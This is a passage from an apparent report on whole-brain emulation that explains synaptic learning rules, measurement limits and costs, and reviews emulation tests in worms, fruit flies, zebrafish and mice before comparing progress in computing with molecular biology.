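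Researchers have compared this equation and the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations with recordings for decades. Modellers used to adjust the equations' settings by hand, but programs now do most of the fitting. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some programs repeatedly vary the settings at random and keep the best, while newer ones calculate how each setting affects the error, as AI training does. The Swiss Blue Brain Project built a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living tissue, although the modellers had inferred the wiring from where the cells' branches came close together.

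The equations for firing therefore seem good enough to build on. Researchers mainly lack the settings for particular cells. A good fit doesn't prove they have found the right ones, because quite different settings can produce almost the same activity.

The Tsodyks–Markram model represents brief changes in synapses by giving each synapse a stock of neurotransmitter. Every spike uses a fraction U of what is left, and the stock gradually recovers. If U is 0.5 and spikes arrive too quickly for any recovery, three successive signals have strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A synapse with five times the stock and a U of 0.1 also starts at 0.5, but its third signal is about 0.4, more than three times as strong as the first synapse's.

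This model fits laboratory data well despite its simplicity. Researchers usually set its numbers by stimulating one neuron while recording from its partner, but *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* (2026) notes that these numbers remain hard to measure directly across large populations in living brains. It also explains that the effects of learning can depend on whether it changes a synapse's overall strength or U. A learning rule that gets only the overall strength right may still produce the wrong response to a burst of spikes.

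### A rule for lasting change

Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in changes to its synapses that last for hours or longer. The best-known learning rule for such changes is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. For one pair of spikes, the change in the synapse's strength w is

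Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first, and

Δw = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ₋) if the receiver fires first.

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes, and e is about 2.718. A₊ and A₋ are the largest possible steps up and down, while τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. *Syn2Logic* (2026), a paper on automating the design of brain-like hardware, sets both A's to 0.01, both τ's to 20 milliseconds and the starting strength w to 0.5. If the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver, w rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or about 0.006, to 0.506. If the receiver fires 10 milliseconds before the sender, w falls to 0.494.

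The evidence for this rule comes from rather unnatural conditions. According to *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout*, researchers measured the classic version in cultured neurons at room temperature, in fluid with a high concentration of calcium. Calcium entering the receiving neuron triggers the change, so its concentration matters. *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, a review, describes experiments that varied the calcium around one type of synapse in the hippocampus. The classic rule appeared at a concentration of 3 millimolar. At 1.8 the synapses only weakened, whichever neuron fired first, and at 1.3 they didn't change. The natural level in young rodents is 1.3 to 1.8. The classic rule returned when the experimenters paired the spikes 5 to 10 times a second instead of once every three seconds, or made the receiving neuron fire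 three or four times instead of once.

STDP also can't account for some learning seen in living animals. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, another review, describes synapses in the hippocampus that strengthen after a single long voltage pulse in the receiving neuron's branches, even if the input arrived seconds before or after the pulse. With a τ of 20 milliseconds, the STDP formula gives almost no change for a gap of one second.

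More detailed rules track the calcium entering each synapse. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* (Chindemi, Abdellah and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that adds up this calcium over time. The synapse weakens when the total passes one threshold and strengthens when it passes a higher one. The researchers fitted 11 numbers to experiments on two types of connection in rat cortex, then tested the same numbers on experiments they had kept back. The model correctly predicted how much synapses would strengthen at faster firing rates than those used in the fitting, and matched results for a third type of connection. It predicted too much strengthening for one set of recordings from the visual cortex, and it also failed on a cell type whose synapses change through a different mechanism.

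That is a good result for a model with so few adjustable numbers, and it suggests that many cell types could share one rule. But all the experiments used slices from rodents 9 to 21 days old and covered only a few of the possible pairings of cell types. When Chindemi and colleagues reduced the calcium to the level in a living brain, the model predicted qualitatively different learning. An emulated office worker would need rules that hold for an adult human brain in normal use.

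Recent work in living mice makes a single learning rule look less likely. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found two rules within the same neurons. Synapses on the upper branches strengthened when they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on the lower branches strengthened when they were active as the neuron fired. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening only on the lower branches. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Wright says people typically regard plasticity as uniform within the brain.

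The two findings may be compatible. A neuron's spikes fade as they travel out along its branches, so the same calcium chemistry could appear to follow different rules in different parts of the cell. If so, builders would need one good chemical model and the shape of each cell. Otherwise, they would need separate measurements for each part of each cell type.

Rewiring over days to weeks is even harder to model. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* tracked inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. These synapses make a neuron less likely to fire. After fear training, those on the neurons' branches reorganised, while those at the start of the axon became more stable. Researchers can write equations for particular cases like this, but no generally accepted rule predicts which neurons will connect next.

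### Why nobody can simply watch a brain learn

The obvious way to find a learning rule is to measure the same synapse in detail before and after an animal learns something, but electron and expansion microscopy destroy the tissue, so they can measure it only once. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light to see deeper into living tissue, can image the same synapse day after day. But their resolution is about 0.5 to 1 micrometre, and a synapse is only 0.2 to 0.8 micrometres wide. They can therefore show that a synapse has grown or disappeared, but not how its molecules are arranged.

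Recording electrical activity involves a different compromise, between the number of cells and the speed. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures, mostly for mice:

| Method | Neurons at once | Speed | Main limits |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Patch clamp (a glass pipette sealed to the cell) | One or a few | Over 10,000 samples a second | Lasts minutes to hours, mostly in slices or cultures |
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Millisecond precision | Only reach cells close to the probe |
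| Calcium imaging (cells glow when active) | Up to 1 million | 2 images a second at that scale | Misses single spikes and deep regions |
| Voltage imaging (cells glow as voltage changes) | Over 300 | 400 images a second | Faint signal, and the light damages cells |

A million neurons is just over 1% of a mouse brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, but both were too slow to catch every spike. In people, an fMRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre over several seconds. Researchers have sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons.

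To tell whether two neurons are connected, researchers have to stimulate one and watch the other. Recording more cells isn't enough by itself, because two neurons that always fire together may be connected or may both be driven by a third. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons light-sensitive proteins so that a flash of light switches them on or off. Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in the roundworm's head this way. The signals often took routes that the connectome didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

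### Three ways round the problem

One option is to search for learning rules that make a model match recorded brain activity or perform a task. Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, automated this search for simulated brain circuits that had to solve simple memory tasks. They found several rules that worked equally well, and their method did worse as the rules or tasks became more complex. Biologists may therefore be unable to tell from the brain's activity which rule it uses. Someone building a substitute worker might accept any rule that works, but two rules that do equally well in a short test may give different results over a year of office work.

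The second option is to experiment on cultured neurons. Researchers would grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them in a chosen way, preserve them at a chosen moment and read out their molecules. The readout destroys the cell, so each experiment gives only one result. The 2026 memo that estimated how many chips an emulation needs also put the cost at roughly $30 to $100 per measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

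Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 cell types, and researchers test each with ten patterns of input, in ten chemical states, at ten points in time. That takes a million measurements, even if none are repeated. If two more factors matter, such as the cell's age and the type of neuron it connects to, and each has ten values, the total rises to 100 million. The calcium experiments show how easily an artificial environment can change the result, so even a very large set of measurements could describe how cells learn in a dish rather than in a brain.

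Molecular simulation could avoid the need for experiments on cells in a dish. A program would follow the molecules at a synapse and calculate how the synapse's strength changes, and researchers would then look for a simpler rule that gives the same results. The memo's benchmark is a simulation by Bartol and colleagues of one signalling pathway at one synapse, which took about 2,400 hours on a single processor core to cover ten seconds of biological time. Lasting changes take minutes to hours and involve many more pathways, so the memo estimates that one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million. A million measurements would cost at least $20 billion.

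Each simulation records every step instead of just the end, which could make it worth 10 to 100 laboratory experiments, according to the memo. Even then, simulation is more expensive than experiments in most cases. It has more room to improve, since better algorithms and cheaper chips would lower its price, whereas the neurons used in experiments will still need months to mature. But simulation also needs accurate reaction rates and molecule counts, which have to come from experiments.

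### How a 1% error grows

Suppose an emulation's learning rule leaves a synapse 1% too strong each day, and the errors compound. After 100 days the synapse is 1.01^100, or 2.7, times as strong as it should be. After a year it is 38 times as strong. If the daily errors are random and equally likely to weaken or strengthen the synapse, they mostly cancel, and the typical error after 100 days is only about 10%. A small consistent bias is much more harmful than random noise of the same size. It is also hard to detect, because a 1% error would hardly show up in a one-day test.

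Living brains have a similar problem. Many learning rules, including STDP, are Hebbian: they strengthen synapses between neurons that are active together. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more readily, which can strengthen the synapse again. Several mechanisms counteract this. In synaptic scaling, a neuron that has been firing too much weakens all its incoming synapses by the same proportion. Changes at some synapses can also cause opposite changes at others on the same neuron. The neuron itself may become harder to excite, or the inhibitory synapses on it may strengthen.

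If such a mechanism removed a tenth of the excess every day, the synapse in the example would level off at about 10% too strong instead of growing without limit. An emulation with working stabilisers could tolerate many imperfect rules.

But the stabilisers need accurate models too. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, point out that the stabilisers measured in experiments are too slow, and that simulated networks using only these become unstable. *Stability and learning in excitatory synapses by nonlinear inhibitory plasticity* reports that synaptic scaling takes hours to days, while Hebbian change takes seconds to minutes. Zenke and Gerstner conclude that brains must also have fast stabilisers, and suggest that bursts of intense firing may act as one by weakening some of a neuron's synapses. An emulation that included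 only the well-measured mechanisms could fail within minutes.

*Memory by a thousand rules* used an automated search to find thousands of sets of four learning rules, covering every combination of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, that kept a simulated network stable. Most of the rules were unstable on their own. Simple forms of memory, such as recognising something new, appeared almost automatically in the stable networks. Builders may therefore not need the brain's exact rules to get a stable network that learns something.

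Keeping a particular worker's skills is harder. Synaptic scaling multiplies the strengths of all of a neuron's incoming synapses by the same factor, so it can correct their total but not an error in one synapse relative to the others. An emulated bookkeeper could have normal levels of brain activity and still gradually lose what the original knew about tax.

### Drugs, injuries and single molecules

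Optimists reply that brains cope with much larger disturbances than a slightly wrong equation would cause. People can lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, and, as Hanson points out, people can work while on moderate doses of drugs.

The pessimists' evidence concerns learning and mood more than moment-to-moment thinking. According to the 2026 memo, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and common antidepressants change how people process emotions. Changing a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think. Lack of sleep disrupts memory storage, partly by interfering with protein production. Most of the learning rules in use include no term for any of these effects.

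For paid work, some of these examples support the optimists' view. People with either version of the COMT enzyme hold ordinary jobs, and so do millions who take antidepressants. An employer could accept an emulation whose temperament differed somewhat from the original's. Failing to form new memories would be much more serious, because the result would be close to a frozen emulation.

Brain injury is an imperfect comparison for a faulty emulation, because removing part of a brain leaves the chemistry of the remaining cells intact, whereas a mistake in a learning rule affects every synapse that uses it. Drugs are a closer match because they act throughout the brain, but a person taking one still has all the brain's natural stabilisers. An emulation would have only those that its builders had found and modelled correctly. According to the memo, wrong rules could push it into states that no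 living brain can enter.

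## Testing emulations on worms, flies, fish and mice

An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could run for weeks before anyone noticed, so builders need tests that expose faults early. Small animals are the obvious choice for developing these tests, because their brains are cheap to scan and emulate, and researchers can repeatedly check the emulation's output against living animals.

### Four tests and what each can miss

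The simplest test is whether a model can forecast brain activity in recordings that researchers didn't use to fit it. A good forecast doesn't show that the model works the way the brain does, because calcium recordings change slowly. A program that doesn't model synapses can do well for several seconds by continuing recent patterns.

Experimenters can test an emulation by silencing or activating a neuron in the animal, doing the same in the model and comparing the results. This test is harder for an inaccurate model to pass than one based on observation alone, because it separates the neurons that drive a behaviour from those that merely fire at the same time. The main weakness is that a model can be right about one well-studied reflex and wrong about the rest of the brain. High scores can also mislead, because if most neurons have no effect on a behaviour, a model that always predicts "no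 effect" will usually be right.

Researchers can also connect the model to a simulated body and watch what it does. Of the tests, this is the closest to what an employer would care about, but also the easiest to misread. The brain model usually moves the legs through a controller, a program that turns a few signals into coordinated steps. If somebody has already trained the controller to walk, lifelike walking is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. Fitted parameters cause the same problem, because almost any network can produce the right movement with enough adjustable numbers between its neurons and the muscles.

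Learning is the most demanding test. Researchers give the animal and the model the same training, then compare how fast each learns, what else changes and how long the learning lasts. But the builders choose the model's learning rule, so the model may learn a task only because they picked a rule that works for it. A fair test would use tasks that the builders did not use to choose the rule.

One control that helps with all of these is to repeat the test with a shuffled connectome, in which, for instance, each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets different partners. If the shuffled network does just as well, the result doesn't depend on the wiring.

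### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* looks like the ideal first case, with 302 neurons and a wiring diagram dating from 1986. Researchers were modelling its crawling by 1991. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began around 2011, was far more ambitious. It aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). The project combined a nervous system, modelled in places down to the ion channels, with a soft body in simulated fluid.

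The simulated body can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals passed only from the nervous system to the body, so the simulated worm could not sense anything. Researchers had recorded only a few of the real worm's ion channels and had to estimate the others from related channels in other species. Finding food, seeking a comfortable temperature and learning remained future goals.

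BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, added the missing feedback. It has 136 neurons with many compartments each, 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real worm does. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings of the worm's brain. The correlations between the model's neurons closely match those in the recordings, but this is mostly evidence that the adjustment worked. Removing the synapses or gap junctions disrupted the activity and impaired forward movement, which shows that the crawling depends on the network but not that the network matches the worm's.

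Other researchers have tried to forecast neural activity directly, without using the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict 20 to 30 steps ahead, at about 0.7 seconds a step. For the type of network that improved most steadily with more data, doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend held, forecasting 180 steps ahead, or roughly two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

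*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movements from neural recordings withheld from its training. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so a model of all of them is hard to learn. The researchers simplified the problem by treating the neurons as independent of one another once the behaviour is known. This works well for inferring movement from neural activity, but it leaves out how the neurons drive each other, which an emulation has to reproduce.

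### A fly brain that predicts experiments

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its best model has passed harder tests. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons from the adult brain connectome published the same year. Every neuron is an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The only free parameter is how far a single synapse moves the receiving neuron's voltage. No neuron fires until the researchers stimulate some of them.

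The team first tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at a moderate rate, MN9 fired in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of 100.

The team then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make the proboscis lift when activated, and tested the predictions by activating the same types in living flies with light. Of the 11 types predicted to lift it, 10 did, as did 4 of the other 95. The predictions were therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but because only 14 types lifted the proboscis, predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. Finding 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive than the overall score.

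Silencing neurons gave similar results. The model predicted that six types of neuron were needed for flies to extend the proboscis to water, and five of them were. It predicted that five other types that respond to water were not needed, and it was right about four.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The model predicted that one group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly that tastes strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both points, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons draw flies towards low concentrations of salt. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Someone reading the wiring diagram would probably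 have expected both groups to activate it.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the 106 cell types. The model misses behaviours that start when one neuron releases another from inhibition, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. It also made a wrong prediction about a neuron called Usnea. Further experiments suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

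These are good results for such crude neurons, and they support Hanson's view that an emulation can leave out much of a cell's detail. But they cover only short reactions in two well-mapped circuits. As Schons points out, most of the virtual brain was inactive during feeding, and the model can't fly, socialise, learn or sing.

### Putting the fly's brain in a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, stopping to groom off virtual dust, and then eating. Futurism quoted Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross describing "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 model and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, is Eon's head of engineering.

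Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes the brain as essentially the 2024 model with a published model of the fly's visual system attached. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon used a few of them to control turning, forward speed and grooming, and set the strength of each one's effect by hand. Controllers already trained by other software to imitate walking flies then moved the legs. The company called the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affected behaviour.

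Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a deliberately absurd counterexample. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained another network to translate between them, producing a "digital sphinx" that could walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network attached to the fly body in the same way might walk as well, and that Eon hasn't published enough detail to show whether its model is better than that. Shiu partly agreed, calling the fly "not a full blown copy" and suggesting the name "embodied model" instead.

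The sphinx doesn't copy Eon's method exactly, since Eon set the links between brain and body by hand. But the objection still holds, because the walking came from the controller. Walking is a poor test of the brain even in a real fly. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes two studies that found a dedicated walking circuit in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This circuit lets even headless flies walk, and Eon's model had no nerve cord.

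In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 cells from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, using the 2024 model's settings without further fitting. Before attaching a body, they tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven pathways met the criterion and stopped working when the researchers shuffled the wiring. Four failed, and the other four worked only with additions or qualifications. One of these needed an electrical connection that the connectome doesn't record.

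The team then put the network in a simulated body and let it search for odour sources. Across nine arenas with 32 sources, the simulated flies reached 95% of the sources. Flies with shuffled wiring reached 18%. When the researchers replayed the same leg commands with the senses turned off, the flies reached 2%.

This looks like strong evidence that the real wiring produces navigation, until one looks at how the network moves the legs. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and traced the navigation to a rule that the builders had written by hand. The rule slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, and the network contributes a single number that says how attractive the odour is. With the rule switched off, the fly found no more sources than a random walk. With the number fixed at 1, the three versions of the fly did about equally well:

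| Version of the network | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---:|
| Real wiring | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 22.9 |
| Odour-memory region disabled | 24.8 |

With the real wiring and the number left free, the rebuild reached 71% of the sources instead of 95%, short of the standard Muñoz Arias had set beforehand. Still, the result explains why the shuffled flies failed in both versions. Shuffling changed the one number, and the rule steered the flies. The original experiment therefore shows that the wiring produces a sensible judgement of the odour, but not that it contains a working navigation circuit.

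The learning test has the same problem. Minnick and colleagues added a rule under which dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for odour memory. After training, simulated flies that had approached an odour turned away from it. But in the original network, any odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5–10% in a living fly, so training on one odour changed the response to every other odour by about the same amount. The team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength before the learning became reasonably specific. The trained fly's turn also depends on the hand-written steering rule.

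Muñoz Arias also tested what the wiring alone can do, using the nervous systems of one female and one male fly. Sugar made both extend the proboscis. Pushing a leg joint made the muscles resist, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. Neither fly could stand or walk on six legs without an added controller, and both tipped over within a quarter of a second in free flight. The network could supply turning directions to a trained flight controller but couldn't replace it.

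The shuffles help show how accurate a connectome has to be. Feeding survived when neurons swapped partners within the same cell type, but almost disappeared when the synapse counts were shuffled. An average wiring plan may therefore be enough to give a generic fly basic reflexes. It is less likely to be enough for copying an individual's memories, which probably depend on exactly which cells connect.

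Gaps in the map are an unlikely explanation for the missing coordination, because these connectomes cover the entire brain and nerve cord. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may be a poor guide to how strong a connection is, that the model lacks neuromodulators and most gap junctions, or that the simulated body doesn't move like a real one. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

### Zebrafish forecasts

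Larval zebrafish are the best animals for testing forecasts of brain activity because they have transparent heads and about 100,000 neurons. The main benchmark, ZAPBench, uses data from one fish. Researchers recorded over 70,000 of its neurons about once a second for two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and sudden darkness. Programs train on part of the recording from eight of the scenes, then predict the rest of those eight and all of the ninth.

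Immer and colleagues trained a network on the raw three-dimensional video instead of on separate readings for each neuron. It forecast better than programs that work neuron by neuron when given a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In the unseen scene, it forecast the next second better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish did not improve its forecasts, although Zanichelli and colleagues caution that one failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the approach could work.

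Even with a perfect score on ZAPBench, none of these programs would be an emulation, because they don't model the fish's wiring or body. The recording is also about 100 times too slow to follow the fish's fastest neurons. It is promising mainly because researchers are mapping the connectome of the same fish. Once the map is finished, they will be able to add the wiring to a forecasting program and measure how much it improves the forecasts, which nobody has been able to do for a whole vertebrate brain.

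A smaller study gives some reason for optimism. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of one fish's brainstem that holds the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the synapse counts. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish, so the researchers couldn't have obtained the match by fitting it to the mapped fish's activity.

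Liu and colleagues' simZFish, also a zebrafish model, is the only model here with a physical body. It reproduces the reflex by which a fish swims to stay in place when its surroundings seem to move. The team built its neural circuit from recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish and tested it successfully outside a simulator, in a swimming robot that held its position in flowing water using only its cameras. But simZFish is closer to good robotics than to a copied brain, because each unit in the circuit stands for a whole population of neurons and the team chose the units to explain this one reflex.

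### Mouse cortex and the billion-euro schedule

Nobody has a whole-brain mouse model to test. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues simulated about 52,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex, less than 0.1% of its brain. They estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the model's firing resembled recordings from living mice. As with BAAIWorm, this match is weaker evidence than a prediction would be, because the model was adjusted to produce it. The MICrONS dataset allows a stricter test because its wiring and recordings come from the same mouse, but proofreaders have finished checking only a small fraction of its axons.

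Forecasting tests on a whole mouse brain may never be possible. Schons expects that reliable recordings of all its neurons won't exist until late this century, if at all. No brain model controls a simulated mouse body, either. For the foreseeable future, researchers will have to judge models of the mouse brain from samples of neurons and interventions in particular circuits.

Two large projects once expected to be well past this stage by now. The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in a 2009 TED talk that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. A year later, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter warning that its approach was too narrow and that it might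 well miss its goals.

Neither project produced a working emulation of a whole rodent or human brain. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex has about 2% as many neurons as a rat brain and a twenty-thousandth as many as a human brain.

Defenders say the work left useful tools and data, which Schons credits while conceding that several of the original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". They also say the projects started too early. When Blue Brain began, nobody had an insect connectome or the large recordings that researchers can make today. Both points are fair, and the second gives some reason to expect faster progress now. It also explains why the schedule failed. Computers became fast enough to run millions of detailed neurons, but researchers still lacked the measurements needed to set those neurons up correctly. A new schedule based mainly on the growth of computing would repeat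 the mistake.

### Which animals have passed which tests

| Animal | Forecasting activity | Effects of interventions | Behaviour in a body | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 20 seconds ahead, without using the wiring | Signals often take routes the wiring doesn't predict | Crawls towards an attractant, with fitted synapses | No |
| Fruit fly | No whole-brain test | Passed for feeding and antennal grooming | Reflexes only; walking and flight need added controllers | One odour lesson, after adjusting synapses |
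| Larval zebrafish | Best for the next few seconds, without using the wiring | No systematic test | Holds position in a current, using a purpose-built circuit | No |
| Mouse | Matches part of the cortex after fitting | No whole-brain test | No brain-controlled body | No |

The fly's feeding and grooming result is the strongest in the table because the researchers made most of the predictions without fitting the model to the answers. No animal's emulation has passed all four tests, and none has come close to reproducing the animal's full range of behaviour.

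### Why there is still no digital worm

Critics of emulation argue that if four decades with the worm's wiring diagram haven't produced a working copy, a human copy must be hopeless.

Schons replies that researchers lack the data to set the model's parameters. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it crawls. A crawling worm is harder to record because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Electrical recordings are more precise, but researchers have to cut the worm open. Researchers also couldn't control the worm's neurons with light until 2005, almost 20 years after the wiring diagram appeared. So for much of those four decades, even a larger team would have lacked the necessary tools.

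The effort has also been small and scattered. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating any brain, and no single laboratory has all the skills needed to emulate a worm. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called in 2021 for a dedicated institute. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to find out how each one responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. One microscope running continuously provides 8,760 hours a year, so even with many failed attempts the project would be small compared with the Human Brain Project.

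The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between neuropeptides and their receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Both worms can still crawl and find food, so either many of those connections hardly matter or something the map leaves out compensates for the differences.

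Most worm neurons also signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the simple equation that worked for the fly's feeding circuit describes them poorly. A brain's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to emulate. This weakens the critics' inference from worms to people, but also means that success with a worm wouldn't prove that the same methods work on a human brain.

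The worm's failure, like the fly that can't stand up, is good evidence that a wiring diagram and plenty of computing power aren't enough. But it gives little reason to think biology is too complex to copy, because nobody has yet made the measurements that a fair attempt would need. If Haspel and colleagues' experiment went ahead and a model built on it still failed, the critics would have a much stronger case.

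The builders of a human emulation will have to infer what most cells do from their structure and chemistry, because nobody can stimulate 86 billion human neurons one at a time. They can learn to make these inferences only in an animal small enough to measure completely, and nobody has yet completely measured one.

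## Comparing the pace of computing and molecular biology

Biologists mapped the roundworm's wiring forty years ago but still can't measure everything its 302 neurons do, whereas a programmer can stop a running program and read any value in it. Contrasts like this make it plausible that people are far better at computing than at molecular biology, and that conventional AI, which mainly needs computing, will therefore be the first to do most paid work. Programs are much easier to change and copy than biological systems. The gap is much smaller in how fast measurements get cheaper, and molecular biology is sometimes ahead.

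### Designed layers and evolved cells

Engineers build computers in layers. A transistor is a switch with three terminals. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make a circuit that adds two digits, and such circuits make up a processor's arithmetic unit. People working on one layer need to know what the layer below does, but not how it does it. For example, a programmer can add up a column of figures without knowing how transistors work.

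Cells evolved, so no designer kept their parts separate. Calcium, for example, carries current into a neuron, triggers the release of neurotransmitter and starts the changes that strengthen a synapse, so an experimenter who alters it to study one of these processes also disturbs the others. Brains may still have layers of some kind, as Hanson's argument about decoupling suggests. But according to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules in the way a microprocessor can.

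Software is also quicker to test. If each trial takes ten minutes, a programmer can run 12,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months before an experiment can begin, which allows four to twelve rounds a year. A laboratory can grow thousands of dishes at once, but that doesn't help when the next experiment depends on the result of the last. Training a leading AI model can also take months, but developers can try most ideas on small models first.

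Copies of a program are identical, so if two behave differently, the cause must lie in their inputs or the machines running them. Living tissue varies, and even similar worms are wired differently. Biologists therefore have to repeat an experiment on many animals to separate an effect from ordinary variation. A finished emulation would be software, with all of computing's advantages, but its builders have to work with cells to create it.

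### A broken radio and a games console

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought biologists' own methods were part of the problem. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happened. Somebody would build a career on finding a wire whose removal silenced the music. Eventually they would catalogue every part and connection.

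The catalogue would help the biologists replace a part that had visibly burnt out. It wouldn't help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither a part's appearance nor its connections show its setting. A trained repairman could still fix the radio. Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram follows standard rules and gives the important numbers for each part, whereas a biologist's diagram typically shows a favourite protein joined to everything else by arrows.

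Lazebnik rejected the claim that cells are too complex for engineers' methods. He argued that if biologists' methods fail on a simple system, they are unlikely to do better on a complicated one, and that the inside of a radio also looks too complex to anyone who hasn't learned electronics. The essay is persuasive about Lazebnik's own field, the study of how cells die, where some 10,000 papers a year were leaving researchers more confused. It applies less well to the electrical side of neuroscience, where modellers have used exact equations since Hodgkin and Huxley. But the radio's adjustable parts are a good analogy for synapses, whose settings a wiring diagram leaves out.

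Fifteen years later, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a similar idea on a real device. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in the Atari games console of the 1970s. They could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors, and they treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

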